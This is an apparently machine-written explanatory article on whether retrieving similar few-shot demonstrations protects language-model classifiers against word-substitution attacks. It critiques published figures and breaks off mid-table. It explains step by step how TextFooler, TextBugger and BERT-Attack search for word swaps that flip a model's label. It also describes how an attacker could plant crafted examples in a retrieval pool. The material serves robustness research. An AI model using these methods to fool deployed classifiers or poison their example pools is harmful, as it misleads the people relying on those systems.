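# Choosing few-shot examples by retrieval as a defence against adversarial text attacks on language models

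## What are retrieved demonstrations and adversarial text attacks?

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In-context learning (ICL), or few-shot prompting, uses the model as a classifier without further training. The user puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt, followed by one last example with its answer left blank. Developers usually have far more solved examples than they want to put in one prompt. They can choose demonstrations at random or retrieve the ones most similar to the text they want to classify.

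An adversarial text attack is a small, deliberate change to a text that keeps its meaning for a human reader but makes the model give the wrong answer. Researchers first proposed retrieval as a way to raise accuracy. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) later measured whether it also makes such attacks less successful, in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*.

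### Few-shot prompting

A prompt for judging film reviews might look like this:

```
Review: a dull plot with stale jokes
Sentiment: negative

Review: superb acting lifts a thin plot
Sentiment: positive

Review: a dull plot and wooden acting
Sentiment:
```

The two labelled reviews are the demonstrations, and the unlabelled one is the test input. The model computes how probable the word "negative" is after the final colon, does the same for "positive", and the more probable word becomes the answer. In symbols,

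$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, x)$$

where $Y$ is the set of labels, $x$ is the test input, and each of the $k$ demonstrations $d_i = (x_i, y_i)$ pairs a text with its label. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models learn the task from the pairing of texts with correct labels, using 12 models of the time, the largest being GPT-3. Giving the demonstrations random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the demonstration texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Min, Lyu and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly convey which labels exist, what sort of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. The texts therefore matter, but a random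 draw from the right dataset supplies the right sort of text just as a retrieved set does.

The particular demonstrations drawn and their order also affect accuracy, and in early models the effect was large. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Reordering the same four could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. They attributed much of this instability to two biases. The model tended to predict whichever label was most common in the prompt, and it also tended to predict labels that appeared near the end. With three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative. In another prompt, with one demonstration of each label and the positive one last, they replaced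 the review to be classified with "N/A", and the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

These biases matter for retrieval because a retriever that collects a review's nearest neighbours doesn't balance their labels. If every neighbour is negative, the examples alone push the model towards a negative label. This helps when the neighbours share the review's true label and hurts otherwise.

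The results of 2021 and 2022 come from models long since superseded, but researchers still study how to select demonstrations. In September 2025, *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) described the choice of demonstrations as the most critical influence on how well in-context learning works. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) treats random selection as the common method when a prompt holds a large number of demonstrations. One reason is that random selection can require less computation. As *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) points out, a model can process a fixed random set once and reuse the stored result for every input, whereas retrieval assembles a new set each time.

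### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) made an early case for retrieval in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 had ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random draws of demonstrations, so they looked for what distinguished good draws from bad ones. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 gave exact answers to 46.0% when its demonstrations were the ten most similar training questions, and to 31.0% when they were the ten least similar. For sentiment, they retrieved three demonstrations from SST-2 for each review in IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. GPT-3 scored 91.99% with retrieved demonstrations, against an average of 87.95% with random ones. A majority vote among the retrieved neighbours' labels, with no language model involved, scored 50.20%, which is about chance, so GPT-3 was not simply copying those labels.

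Any method that retrieves demonstrations needs a pool of labelled examples and a score for how well each one matches the test input. According to *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), the two most common scores are BM25 and cosine similarity.

BM25 comes from document search and counts shared words. *Okapi BM25*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives the standard form, which for a test input $q$ and a pool example $d$ reads

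$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \log\!\left(\frac{N}{\text{df}_t}\right) \cdot \frac{(k_1 + 1)\,\text{tf}_{td}}{k_1\left((1-b) + b\,\dfrac{L_d}{L_{\text{ave}}}\right) + \text{tf}_{td}}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the test input. $N$ is the number of examples in the pool and $\text{df}_t$ is the number of those that contain $t$, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. $\text{tf}_{td}$ counts how often $t$ occurs in $d$. $L_d$ is the length of $d$ in words, and $L_{\text{ave}}$ is the average length across the pool. The constant $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and an example of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1 and two occurrences multiply it by 1.375, but the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. The constant $b$, usually 0.75, controls how heavily the formula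 penalises long examples.

As an example, the review from the prompt above, "a dull plot and wooden acting", can be scored against a pool of three sentences. Without filler words such as "a" and "with", the sentences have four, five and six words, an average of five. "Plot" occurs in two of the three, so its weight is $\log(3/2) = 0.41$. "Dull", "acting" and "wooden" each occur in one, so each has a weight of $\log 3 = 1.10$. The scores below use $k_1 = 1.2$ and $b = 0.75$.

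| Pool sentence | Label | Shared words | Sum of weights | Length adjustment | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dull plot with stale jokes | negative | dull, plot | 1.50 | × 1.09 | 1.64 |
| superb acting lifts a thin plot | positive | acting, plot | 1.50 | × 1.00 | 1.50 |
| charming wooden puppets in a warm, funny film | positive | wooden | 1.10 | × 0.92 | 1.02 |

With $k = 2$, retrieval builds exactly the prompt shown earlier. The example is tiny, but it shows that BM25 doesn't account for sentiment or meaning. The negative sentence ranks above the positive one about superb acting only because it is one word shorter, and the sentence about puppets scores fairly well because it describes them as made of wood.

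(Some versions of BM25 use a different logarithm, $\log\frac{N - \text{df}_t + 0.5}{\text{df}_t + 0.5}$. This turns negative for any word found in more than half the pool, so here sharing the word "plot" would lower a sentence's score. In a pool of thousands, with filler words removed, that seldom comes up.)

Nor does BM25 see any connection between the review and a pool sentence such as "a tedious story with stiff performances", which makes the same complaint in other words. Sentence embeddings are meant to catch that. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement between two vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

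$$\cos(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{q}) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96, because cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. A retriever of this kind computes a vector for every pool example in advance, computes one for the test input when it arrives, and selects the $k$ examples with the highest cosine.

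*Dr.ICL* (2023) compared BM25 with the embedding retriever GTR and found that both chose better demonstrations than random selection did, whether the prompt held one example or several. Yu and colleagues used BM25 and two embedding models: a small general-purpose version of SBERT, and Instructor, which was trained on 330 tasks and accepts a written instruction about what the embedding is for.

### How a word-level attack searches

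Attacks on images usually use gradients to calculate which tiny changes to the pixels would most increase the model's error. Words can't be changed in such small steps, since nothing lies halfway between "dull" and "muted". Text attacks therefore substitute words and check how the model's output changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example, an attack called TextFooler. It is a black-box attack, which means the attacker can submit texts and see the model's label and confidence but cannot look inside the model.

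Suppose a model gives "a dull plot and wooden acting" the label negative with 95% confidence. (The confidence figures in these steps are invented.)

1. Rank the words by importance. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far confidence in the correct label drops. Without "dull" confidence falls to 70%, without "wooden" to 78%, without "plot" only to 93%. "Dull" goes to the top of the list.
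2. Propose replacements for the top word. TextFooler takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and ignores any with a cosine below 0.7.
3. Check constraints. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered sentence must stay close to the original by the cosine of their sentence embeddings.
4. Keep the change that hurts most. If "tedious" leaves confidence at 96% and "muted" brings it down to 62%, "muted" goes in, and the attack moves on to "wooden".
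5. Stop when the label flips. If "stiff" takes confidence in negative down to 46%, the model now answers positive, and "a muted plot and stiff acting" is the finished adversarial example. When several replacements would flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the meaning. If it runs out of words first, the attack has failed.

The importance score in step 1 is a simple difference,

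$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $F_Y(X)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the same text without the word $w$. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence for the new label.

Jin and colleagues tested a neural network on a negative review that described characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". The network classified the original correctly but misclassified it after they changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

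Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained on short film reviews, and cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy only fell to 68.3%. Language models of this kind cope tolerably with random changes but fail when an attacker searches for damaging ones.

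For this search, the attacker needs a service that reports confidence scores and accepts many nearly identical requests. Against BERT, it took an average of 166 queries for a 20-word review and 1,134 for a 215-word one. Preparing the texts on one model and using them on another was much less reliable. Two older kinds of network were still about 85% accurate on long reviews that had fooled BERT, although accuracy fell below 60% when the same method was used on short sentence pairs.

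### TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Much of the research on retrieval and robustness uses three attacks from 2018 to 2020. All three follow the loop above and differ mainly in where the replacements come from.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses typos as well as near words. It generates five "bugs" for each important word. For "foolish", these are "f oolish" (a space inserted), "folish" (a letter deleted), "fooilsh" (two neighbouring letters swapped), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a near word). The attack keeps the bug that most lowers the model's confidence, and fails if the sentence's similarity to the original drops below 0.8. On long texts, it saves computation by first finding the most influential sentences and then ranking the words in them.

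TextBugger's misspellings exploited the fixed dictionaries that classifiers of that period used. Any word missing from the dictionary became the same "unknown" token, so a single typo could hide the most telling word in a review. Li and colleagues tested the attack on commercial sentiment services and reported a 100% success rate against Amazon's and Microsoft's on IMDB reviews, with only 1.2% of the words changed in Amazon's case. Today's language models split an unfamiliar word into fragments, so a typo garbles the word but doesn't erase it. TextBugger's early success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well it works on these models.

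TextFooler replaces words with synonyms and does not introduce misspellings. Its synonym vectors and part-of-speech check are meant to keep the altered text grammatical and close in meaning to the original, and they mostly do. Human judges gave original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, and rated the grammar 4.22 out of 5 for the originals and 4.01 for the altered versions. But the method ignores a word's sense in the sentence when it picks synonyms, so it changed "shows" to "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money.

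*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) addresses that flaw by taking candidates from a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words and can therefore suggest words that fit a given context. The attack ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. It then runs the whole sentence through BERT once and takes the model's top predictions at each position as candidates. The original word stays visible during that pass because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be as good a prediction as any. A word can fit the context and still change the meaning, as "good" and "bad" do in most of the same sentences, so for sentiment tasks the attack also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms.

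On reviews from the website Yelp, BERT-Attack took a BERT classifier from 95.6% accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler reached 6.6% but had to change 12.8%. (An appendix by Yu and colleagues describes BERT-Attack as a character-level method. It replaces whole words.)

Researchers still use these old attacks to test defences. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, chose TextFooler and TextBugger for a benchmark of defences, partly because the standard software library for text attacks contains nothing newer than 2020. Success against these commonly used attacks may be little evidence that a defence would withstand a new one.

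### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it labels correctly after the attack has done what it can to each of them. The attack success rate (ASR), as Yu and colleagues define it, is the fraction of clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

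For TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews, that is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%. Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. The attacked accuracy of 11.5% is far lower because the attack keeps searching until it finds an error.

Wang and Lin call this fraction the "performance drop rate" and reserve "attack success rate" for the percentage of attempted attacks that succeed. The two rates are equal as long as the attack skips inputs that the model already gets wrong. For example, Jin and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate for one network on IMDB. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, so the formula also gives 99.7%.

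ASR can be misleading when a defence changes clean accuracy, as retrieval can, so a fair comparison needs both figures. Suppose random selection gives 80% accuracy on clean text and 41% under attack, while retrieval gives 90% and 45%. Retrieval has the worse ASR, at 50% against 48.8%, even though it classifies more reviews correctly under attack. A low ASR can also make a weak model look robust. Wang and Lin argued that a low ASR means little when clean accuracy is poor, and they left generative language models such as Llama 3 8B out of their benchmark because those models had lower clean accuracy than smaller specialised classifiers.

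### Where an attacker can strike

A few-shot prompt contains text from two sources, and an attacker may control either of them.

In a test-input attack, the attacker alters the text that the model has to classify but does not change the pool. Anyone who can submit a review, a comment or an email can try it. TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack all began as test-input attacks on classifiers that had no demonstrations.

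In a demonstration attack, the attacker leaves the test input unchanged and alters the wording or labels of the solved examples. The attacker must be able to add or change examples in the pool, which is plausible when a company builds its pool from customer feedback or web text.

Retrieval uses the test input to choose demonstrations, while random selection ignores it. A person who rewrites a review may therefore also change which demonstrations the model sees, without altering the pool. Someone who can add an example to the pool can also exploit retrieval by wording the example to resemble the inputs they want to target, and the retriever will fetch it for exactly those inputs.

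### Adversarial training

The established defence is to show the model adversarial examples while it is still learning. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on each training example. Adversarial training reduces its error on the worst altered version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \right]$$

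Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $S(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to the text $x$, and $\ell$ measures the error on the correct label $y$. The method alternates between attacking the text (the inner maximum) and training the model to reduce the resulting error (the outer minimum).

Wang and Lin identify the inner step as the part that takes the most computation for text. At TextFooler's rate of 166 queries per short review, attacking a training set of 9,000 reviews would take about 1.5 million queries, and the results start to become outdated as soon as the model's weights change. To reduce this work, some researchers attack the finished model once, add the successful examples to the training data and train again. In a small test of this, Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on attacked film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, which still left most of the reviews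 misclassified. Others perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model, where gradients are available, but a perturbed vector may not correspond to any actual word. Wang and Lin cite that mismatch as a common explanation for the limited success of these methods.

All of this requires fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further, and Yu and colleagues think this takes too much memory for large language models. Retrieval changes only which solved examples go into the prompt, so a developer with a pool of labelled examples and a search function can try it even on a model available only through a company's online service.

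## Does retrieval make attacks on the test input less successful?

In the main direct test, Yu and colleagues attacked the same language model with random demonstrations in its prompt and with retrieved ones. Retrieval helped a little on average. The attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of the model's accuracy that the attacks destroyed, was 59% with random demonstrations and 54% to 55% with retrieved ones. Depending on the dataset and the retriever, retrieval lowered the ASR by as much as 14 percentage points or raised it by almost 3.

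### The experiment

Yu and colleagues ran their main tests on LLaMA-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that newer models have since overtaken. For each of six datasets, they drew the few-shot examples from the training set and attacked the test examples.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Labels | Pool | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 2 | 67,348 | 872 |
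| MR | Is a short film review positive or negative? | 2 | 8,530 | 1,066 |
| CR | Is a customer's comment on a product positive or negative? | 2 | 3,394 | 376 |
| RTE | Does a passage support a statement? | 2 | 2,489 | 277 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 8,832 | 982 |
| TREC | What kind of answer does a question call for, such as a person, a place or a number? | 6 | 5,452 | 500 |

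The main results use eight demonstrations. Yu and colleagues ran random selection with three random seeds and averaged the results. They ran each retriever once, because it always returns the same demonstrations for the same text. The team tested every combination of dataset and selection method against TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and left the pool unaltered.

### The average result

These are the attack success rates, in percent, averaged over the six datasets:

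| Selection method | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.56 | 55.65 | 67.74 | 58.98 |
| BM25 | 49.60 | 52.04 | 62.91 | 54.85 |
| SBERT | 49.84 | 51.51 | 63.48 | 54.94 |
| Instructor | 50.10 | 52.42 | 59.82 | 54.11 |

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report "a 4.87% reduction in Attack Success Rate" (ASR). This is a drop of 4.87 percentage points, from 58.98% to 54.11%, or 8.3% of the original rate. The figure is for Instructor, the best of the three retrievers. BM25 lowered the ASR by 4.13 points and SBERT by 4.04, so using Instructor's result overstates the benefit of retrieval only slightly.

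Instructor leads on average only because of its result against BERT-Attack. Against TextBugger and TextFooler, it had the highest ASR of the three retrievers, though by a point or less. The averages give a developer little reason to prefer one retriever, and BM25, which only counts shared words, does about as well as the two embedding models.

If the model classifies 100 unaltered texts correctly and each is then attacked, it would still classify about 41 correctly with random demonstrations and about 45 or 46 with retrieved ones. Either way, it loses more than half of its correct answers, so it is not robust in any ordinary sense. Readers can easily miss this when later work cites the finding without its size. For example, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) states that retrieval can strengthen a model's defence against altered test inputs, but gives no figure.

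### Differences between datasets

The next table shows the mean ASR over the three attacks for each dataset.

| Dataset | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 40.8 | 43.2 |
| MR | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| CR | 53.0 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 42.6 |
| RTE | 85.3 | 74.1 | 88.2 | 82.5 |
| MNLI | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 51.5 |
| TREC | 59.7 | 52.6 | 45.5 | 54.6 |

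The three retrievers have similar averages, but their largest gains are on different datasets. BM25 gets nearly half of its total gain from RTE, where it cuts the ASR by 11 points. Without RTE, its average gain would be 2.7 points. SBERT gets more than half of its total gain from TREC, where it cuts the ASR by 14 points, and its average gain would be 2.0 points without that dataset. Instructor's gains are spread more widely, with the largest on CR.

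Retrieval makes no real difference on MR with any retriever, or on MNLI with BM25 or SBERT. On RTE, the result depended on the retriever. After TextBugger's changes, the model answered 62 of the 277 questions correctly with BM25's demonstrations and 33 with SBERT's, compared with an average of about 35 with random ones. This would be hard to predict from the idea that similar examples protect the model, since both retrievers supply them.

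SBERT and Instructor lower the ASR by 9 and 7 points on SST-2 but have no effect on MR. This is also surprising, because both datasets consist of short film reviews and random selection has almost the same ASR on each. SST-2's pool is about eight times as large, which may allow closer matches.

But some of the SST-2 gain may be a mistake. In the appendix by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on SST-2 with SBERT is 63.76% after TextBugger and exactly the same after TextFooler. With Instructor it is 63.90% after TextFooler, which a single run over 872 reviews can't produce, because 557 correct answers would be 63.88% and 558 would be 63.99%. Both TextFooler figures are also far higher than those with 2, 4 or 16 demonstrations, where accuracy after TextFooler was at most 53.6% with either retriever.

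If the true figures for eight demonstrations were as high as the best of those others, TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 would be about the same with either retriever as with random selection. Each retriever's average gain over all six datasets would fall by 0.6 points, which would lower the headline figure from 4.87 to about 4.3. The result would still hold, but that is a sizeable change to come from one cell of a table.

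The SST-2 results against BERT-Attack look much more reliable. Under attack, the model's accuracy was 25% to 29% with random demonstrations, depending on how many the prompt held, and 36% to 43% with retrieved ones. Every retriever beat random selection at every number of demonstrations. Instructor's advantage on CR against TextFooler and BERT-Attack is similarly consistent.

### kNN-ICL

Yu and colleagues also tested kNN-ICL, a method that uses similar examples without putting them in the prompt. "kNN" stands for "k nearest neighbours", the few stored examples closest to a new one. The method works in four steps.

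1. Before any test input arrives, the method places each pool example after a few demonstrations and records the probability that the model gives to every possible next word.
2. When a test input arrives, it records the same probabilities for that input.
3. It finds the stored examples whose probabilities most resemble those of the test input. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ.
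4. It mixes the model's own answer with a vote among those neighbours.

The final score for a label $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = 0.8\,p(y) + 0.2\,s(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label and $s(y)$ is the share of the neighbours that carry it. Suppose an attack has pushed the model to 55% positive and 45% negative on a negative review, and three of four neighbours are negative. The score for positive is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.49, and the score for negative is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.51, so the neighbours rescue the right answer. They can only do this when the model is close to undecided. At 70% positive, even a unanimous vote for negative would lose by 0.56 to 0.44.

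kNN-ICL's mean ASR over the three attacks was 56.57%, 2.4 points lower than with random selection. That advantage comes almost entirely from the CR dataset, where the ASR was 39.3% with kNN-ICL and 53.0% with random selection. The average difference over the other five datasets was 0.1 points.

The CR figures are not trustworthy. In the main results, the three attacks on kNN-ICL have success rates of 19.87%, 39.13% and 58.78% on CR. In the appendix, its accuracy after the attack is 29.4% for all three, with a spread of 2.38 each time, and both numbers are the same at 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. With a clean accuracy of 91.87%, an attacked accuracy of 29.4% means a success rate of 68.0%, which matches none of the three published rates. The clean accuracies listed for kNN-ICL on CR at 2, 4 and 16 demonstrations are also identical to those listed for TREC, so someone probably copied part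 of one table into another.

If 29.4% were correct, kNN-ICL's mean ASR would be 61.4%, worse than random selection's. It is therefore unclear from the study whether kNN-ICL helps at all against altered test inputs. These entries don't affect the comparison between random selection and the three retrievers.

### How much could be luck?

The appendix by Yu and colleagues gives a spread for the attacked accuracy of each random result, presumably the standard deviation over the three seeds. It gives no spread for the ASR, so attacked accuracy is the fairest measure to compare here.

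On TREC the spread is large, between 6.5 and 7 points for each attack. SBERT leads random selection there by 15 to 20 points, two to three times the spread, though some of that lead reflects SBERT's higher accuracy on unaltered questions. BM25 leads by only 4 to 10 points, at most one and a half times the spread, so a luckier draw of random demonstrations might have matched it. On MNLI, no retriever's lead exceeds one and a half times the spread for any attack.

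Retrieval does better in 44 of the 54 comparisons, which cover three retrievers, three attacks and six datasets. It leads by more than twice the spread in 19 and never trails by that much. These results are unlikely to come from the draw alone. But 11 of the 19 clear leads are against BERT-Attack, five are against TextFooler and three are against TextBugger. Two of the five TextFooler leads are the doubtful SST-2 figures. The evidence that retrieval helps is therefore much stronger for BERT-Attack than for the other two attacks.

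Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and on some datasets that estimate may be too small. On MR, for instance, the spread for BERT-Attack is half a point, so leads of one to three points count as clear even though they would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

The retrievers' results are uncertain too, because they depend on which test inputs the dataset contains, even though a second run would give the same demonstrations. BM25's accuracy of 22.4% on RTE after TextBugger was measured on 277 questions, so it has a margin of error of about five points in each direction. Instructor's lead of three points is within that margin, while BM25's lead is almost ten points.

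All of these gaps also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives an example from a different defence, adversarial training of a retrieval model. Its attack worked on several partly altered texts at once, keeping the most promising. The defence seemed to lower the success rate much more when the attack could keep 8 texts and take up to 128 steps than when it could keep 16 texts and take up to 512 steps. The attacks that Yu and colleagues used search even less. TextFooler, for example, works on a single altered text and never undoes a change. A four-point gap against such an attack may disappear against a more thorough one.

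### Does the benefit grow with more demonstrations?

Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations and reported that retrieval's advantage grew with the number. (It isn't entirely clear what they counted. The text speaks of 8-shot prompts, but the axis of their chart reads "Number of examples per labels", which would mean 16 demonstrations in an 8-shot prompt for a task with two labels.)

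The entries below are calculated from the accuracies in the appendix. Each is the ASR with random selection minus the average ASR of the three retrievers, in percentage points and averaged over the three attacks. A positive number means that retrieval helped.

| Dataset | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| MR | −3.1 | −2.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CR | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
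| RTE | −3.6 | −0.3 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| MNLI | −6.4 | −4.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| TREC | −2.6 | −2.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| **Average** | **−1.8** | **−0.5** | **4.3** | **6.0** |

The headline finding that retrieval protects against altered inputs holds only for the longer prompts. With two demonstrations, retrieval made the model easier to fool on four of the six datasets. With four, it still did not help on average, although the average improved with each increase in the number of demonstrations.

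When the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 16, the advantage grew only on RTE and CR. It shrank on the other four datasets, disappearing on MR and MNLI. It grew on RTE because random selection's ASR rose from 85% to 90% while BM25's fell from 74% to 58%. BM25's clean accuracy on RTE also dropped by 7 points, which left less accuracy for an attack to destroy. On CR, random selection was unstable at 16 demonstrations, with a clean accuracy of 84% and a spread of almost 13 points between seeds.

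Some entries at the low end of the trend are also doubtful. On CR with BM25, the model's accuracy after BERT-Attack is 0 with 2 and with 4 demonstrations, though the other two retrievers kept between 32% and 43% in the same tests, and BM25 kept 32% with 8. Replacing the zeros with 32% would change the first two averages to about −1.2 and 0.2. The rise between 4 and 8 demonstrations would remain. It is the best-supported part of the claim because five of the six datasets show it, although the rise is absent or small on SST-2 and MR.

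### Do the altered texts keep their right answers?

If an attack changes what a text means, a model may be right to change its answer, and the attack should not count as a success. Yu and colleagues print one example of each attack on RTE, and the examples vary in quality.

In one example, the TextBugger attack changes the statement "maglev is commercially used" to "maglev is commercially utilize", which is bad grammar but means the same thing. The accompanying passage says only that the trains are technically ready for commercial use, so the right answer is still false, but the model switches its answer to true.

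In TextFooler's example, the passage reports a US Supreme Court ruling that juries, not judges, must impose death sentences. The statement to judge is "the supreme court decided that only judges can impose the death sentence", which is false. TextFooler changes it to "the high court decision that only magistrates can impose the death condemnation". This is ungrammatical because the verb "decided" has become a noun, but a reader who guesses at the meaning would still answer false. The model answers true, so the attack succeeded even though retrieval had supplied four demonstrations about capital punishment, all labelled false.

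BERT-Attack's example is harder to defend as a successful attack. A passage describes "heap leach" mining, and the statement to be judged says the industry uses a method known as heap leaching. The attack changes "leaching" to "leachmanufacturing", and the model's answer changes from true to false. Li and colleagues explain that the attack replaces fragments of rare words instead of whole words, which probably produced this odd word. No method has that name, so "false" is arguably the correct answer to the new question, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

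To see how common such cases are, Yu and colleagues gave students 100 RTE examples. Accuracy was 88% on the original texts, 84% after TextBugger, 87% after TextFooler and 82% after BERT-Attack. The average drop is 3.7 points, which the paper reports as 3%. The paper is slightly unclear about whose accuracy the 88% is. The text attributes it to the language model with Instructor's demonstrations, while the table of human results uses it as the baseline for the students. That model scored only 73% on the whole RTE test set, so the 88% is more likely the students' accuracy.

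People therefore did far better than the model. With Instructor's demonstrations, the model's accuracy on RTE fell to 16% after TextBugger, 20% after TextFooler and 2% after BERT-Attack. Changed meanings can't explain accuracy that low. But they could affect the comparison between selection methods, because a drop of 3.7 points is nearly as large as retrieval's average benefit. With only 100 examples, the true drop could easily be several points larger or smaller.

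Other human checks have found more damage, especially on tasks like RTE and MNLI that ask how two texts relate. A single wrong word can change that relation, while a review usually has other words that show its sentiment. When Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler, people gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues found that people correctly labelled 85% of altered IMDB reviews but 70% of altered MNLI pairs. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports a similar figure, 71.5%, for TextFooler on pairs of questions. Many of the errors came from poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

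These numbers also depend on what the judges are asked to do and whether they see the context. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to studies that ask people how similar two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), workers rated word swaps both on their own and inside a fragment of the text. Swaps from one attack, PWWS, scored about as well as TextFooler's on their own but worse in context, because PWWS's dictionary often supplied a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. The students in the RTE check had a more useful task, since they had to answer the question itself.

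The RTE results therefore call for the most caution. BM25's large gain on RTE raises its average considerably, and RTE also accounts for most of the growth between 8 and 16 demonstrations.

It is hard to say which way changed meanings would bias the comparison. An attack alters more words when the model's answer is harder to change. If retrieval makes the answer harder to change, the altered texts will have lost more of their meaning, and the measured ASR will be too high. The opposite error is also possible. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". If a retriever surrounded that review with negative examples and the model still answered "negative", the test would record a successful defence, although the model had misread a review that was now positive. Human raters found that the original label survived in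 only 61% to 74% of the collection's altered texts, depending on the attack.

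## Does retrieval cost accuracy on unaltered inputs?

On average, retrieval slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. LLaMA-2-7B labelled 79.90% of the texts correctly with eight random demonstrations, and between 81.36% and 83.17% with retrieved ones. Much of that gain comes from a single dataset. On RTE, some retrievers raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered text. Studies from 2024 to 2026 report effects ranging from a 15-point gain to a small loss. The result seems to depend largely on whether similar texts in the task tend to have the same label.

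### Why a defence might cost accuracy

Word-level attacks work because models rely heavily on a few words. In the review "a dull plot and wooden acting", changing "dull" to "muted" removes strong evidence that the review is negative. A defence can limit the damage by making the model rely less on any one word, but the model will then misjudge some unaltered reviews in which a word like "dull" is the only clue. The usual worry about defences is therefore that they make models more robust but less accurate on unaltered inputs.

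One of the defences that Yu and colleagues tried on RTE combined random deletions of text with demonstrations chosen by BM25. Average accuracy under attack rose from 18.5% to 19.7%, while accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 71.5% to 69.2%.

Retrieval could preserve accuracy on unaltered inputs because it changes only the few-shot examples, but it can lower accuracy when the nearest examples have the wrong label.

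### Clean accuracy in the main test

These are the clean accuracies with eight demonstrations, in percent:

| Dataset | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.66 | 94.61 | 95.18 | 94.84 |
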